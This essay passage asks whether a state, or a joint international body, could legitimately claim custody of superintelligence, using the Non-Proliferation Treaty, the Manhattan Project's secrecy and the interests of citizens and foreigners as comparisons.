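The nuclear-armed states' promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament had no deadline and no penalty. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986. The total later fell to around 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. The treaty was first set to run for 25 years, which gave the other members a chance to demand progress before renewing it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely and lost that leverage. The following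 year the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations, not just hold them. The Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states in 2014, but only three of them had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases two years later without deciding whether any state had broken the promise.

A state that asked for sole custody of superintelligence might similarly promise to share the benefits or hand over control once the danger had passed. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the first state to build superintelligence might stay ahead indefinitely. If that state broke its promise, other countries would have nothing to withhold in response. They should therefore insist on deadlines, inspections and shared control before the project succeeds, while the builder still needs their chips,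 their scientists or their restraint.

### Citizens and foreigners

A state may have a fair claim to authority over its own citizens and almost none over anyone else.

| Test | The state's own citizens | People abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who causes the danger? | Partly their own government, partly its rivals | Partly a government they can't vote out |
| Are they better off? | Perhaps, if the AI prevents more attacks than it provokes | Only if the state also protects them and doesn't use the AI against them |
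| Did they agree? | Through elections, if they knew about the project | No, unless their own government freely agreed for them |
| Can they correct it? | Through votes, courts and the press | Mainly through their own governments |

Secrecy weakens a state's claim that its citizens have authorized it to build dangerous AI, because an election can't do much to authorize a project voters have never heard of. During the Second World War, most members of Congress who voted money for the Manhattan Project didn't know what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Some secrecy may be unavoidable, but a government can still publish the limits it has set, the risks it accepts and the name of whoever can stop the work.

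A state's citizens and people elsewhere can have opposite interests. Suppose everyone in the world faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A country of 300 million people builds an AI that lowers the risk to 6 percent for its own people and raises it to 12 percent for the other 7.7 billion. Its government can truthfully tell voters that it has made them safer, although the average risk worldwide has risen to nearly 12 percent. But its voters can't accept the extra risk on everyone else's behalf.

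Under two of the three views, such a state has no authority over foreigners, because it wrongfully endangered them and they never agreed to its rule. Under the third, the protection it gives now is enough for some authority. If American officials warn that a leaked model is attacking hospitals, a hospital in Nairobi should probably follow their instructions for disconnecting it. But following those instructions once doesn't oblige Kenya to leave all frontier AI to the United States.

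The state should still warn foreigners about dangers it has created, share the repairs and pay for the damage. If it treats them only as bystanders, they are likely to look for protection elsewhere, and its attempt to be the only safe holder may leave it with more holders to worry about. UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty* summarizes a column by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote that the dispute and the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were leading some countries to consider building their own AI on Chinese open-source code.

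### Whether shared custody escapes the charge

Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, are a modern counterpart to Baruch's international authority. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project. They do suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a dangerous system together.

If the United States and China held the most powerful AI jointly, neither would need to race the other, and the world would probably be safer. But people in Brazil might still feel that they depended for protection on the same states that endangered them. Adding more states doesn't solve this if the members keep the same privileges. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each can veto any Council attempt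 to punish it.

A shared body's activities matter more than the number of states that belong to it. Baruch's authority would have had the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives, so it would have produced some of the danger itself. An AI body that kept building stronger models would have the same problem. One that only inspected data centres and stopped dangerous projects, including its members' own, would be close to what Tilly meant by a legitimate protector, because it would have done little to create the danger it guarded people against.

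A joint body of states that build dangerous AI would need authority over states that hadn't joined. It could justifiably stop a non-member from releasing a model that threatened everyone, because anybody may stop a risk that serious. But to forbid a non-member such as Brazil from building models that members may build, it would need a better reason than that its members built them first. It could give Brazil a vote on the rules and a share of the inspectors, and apply the same limits to every member. If the members refused and kept the strongest models for themselves, Brazil could help them stop a dangerous release without accepting that they alone may decide who builds the next model.
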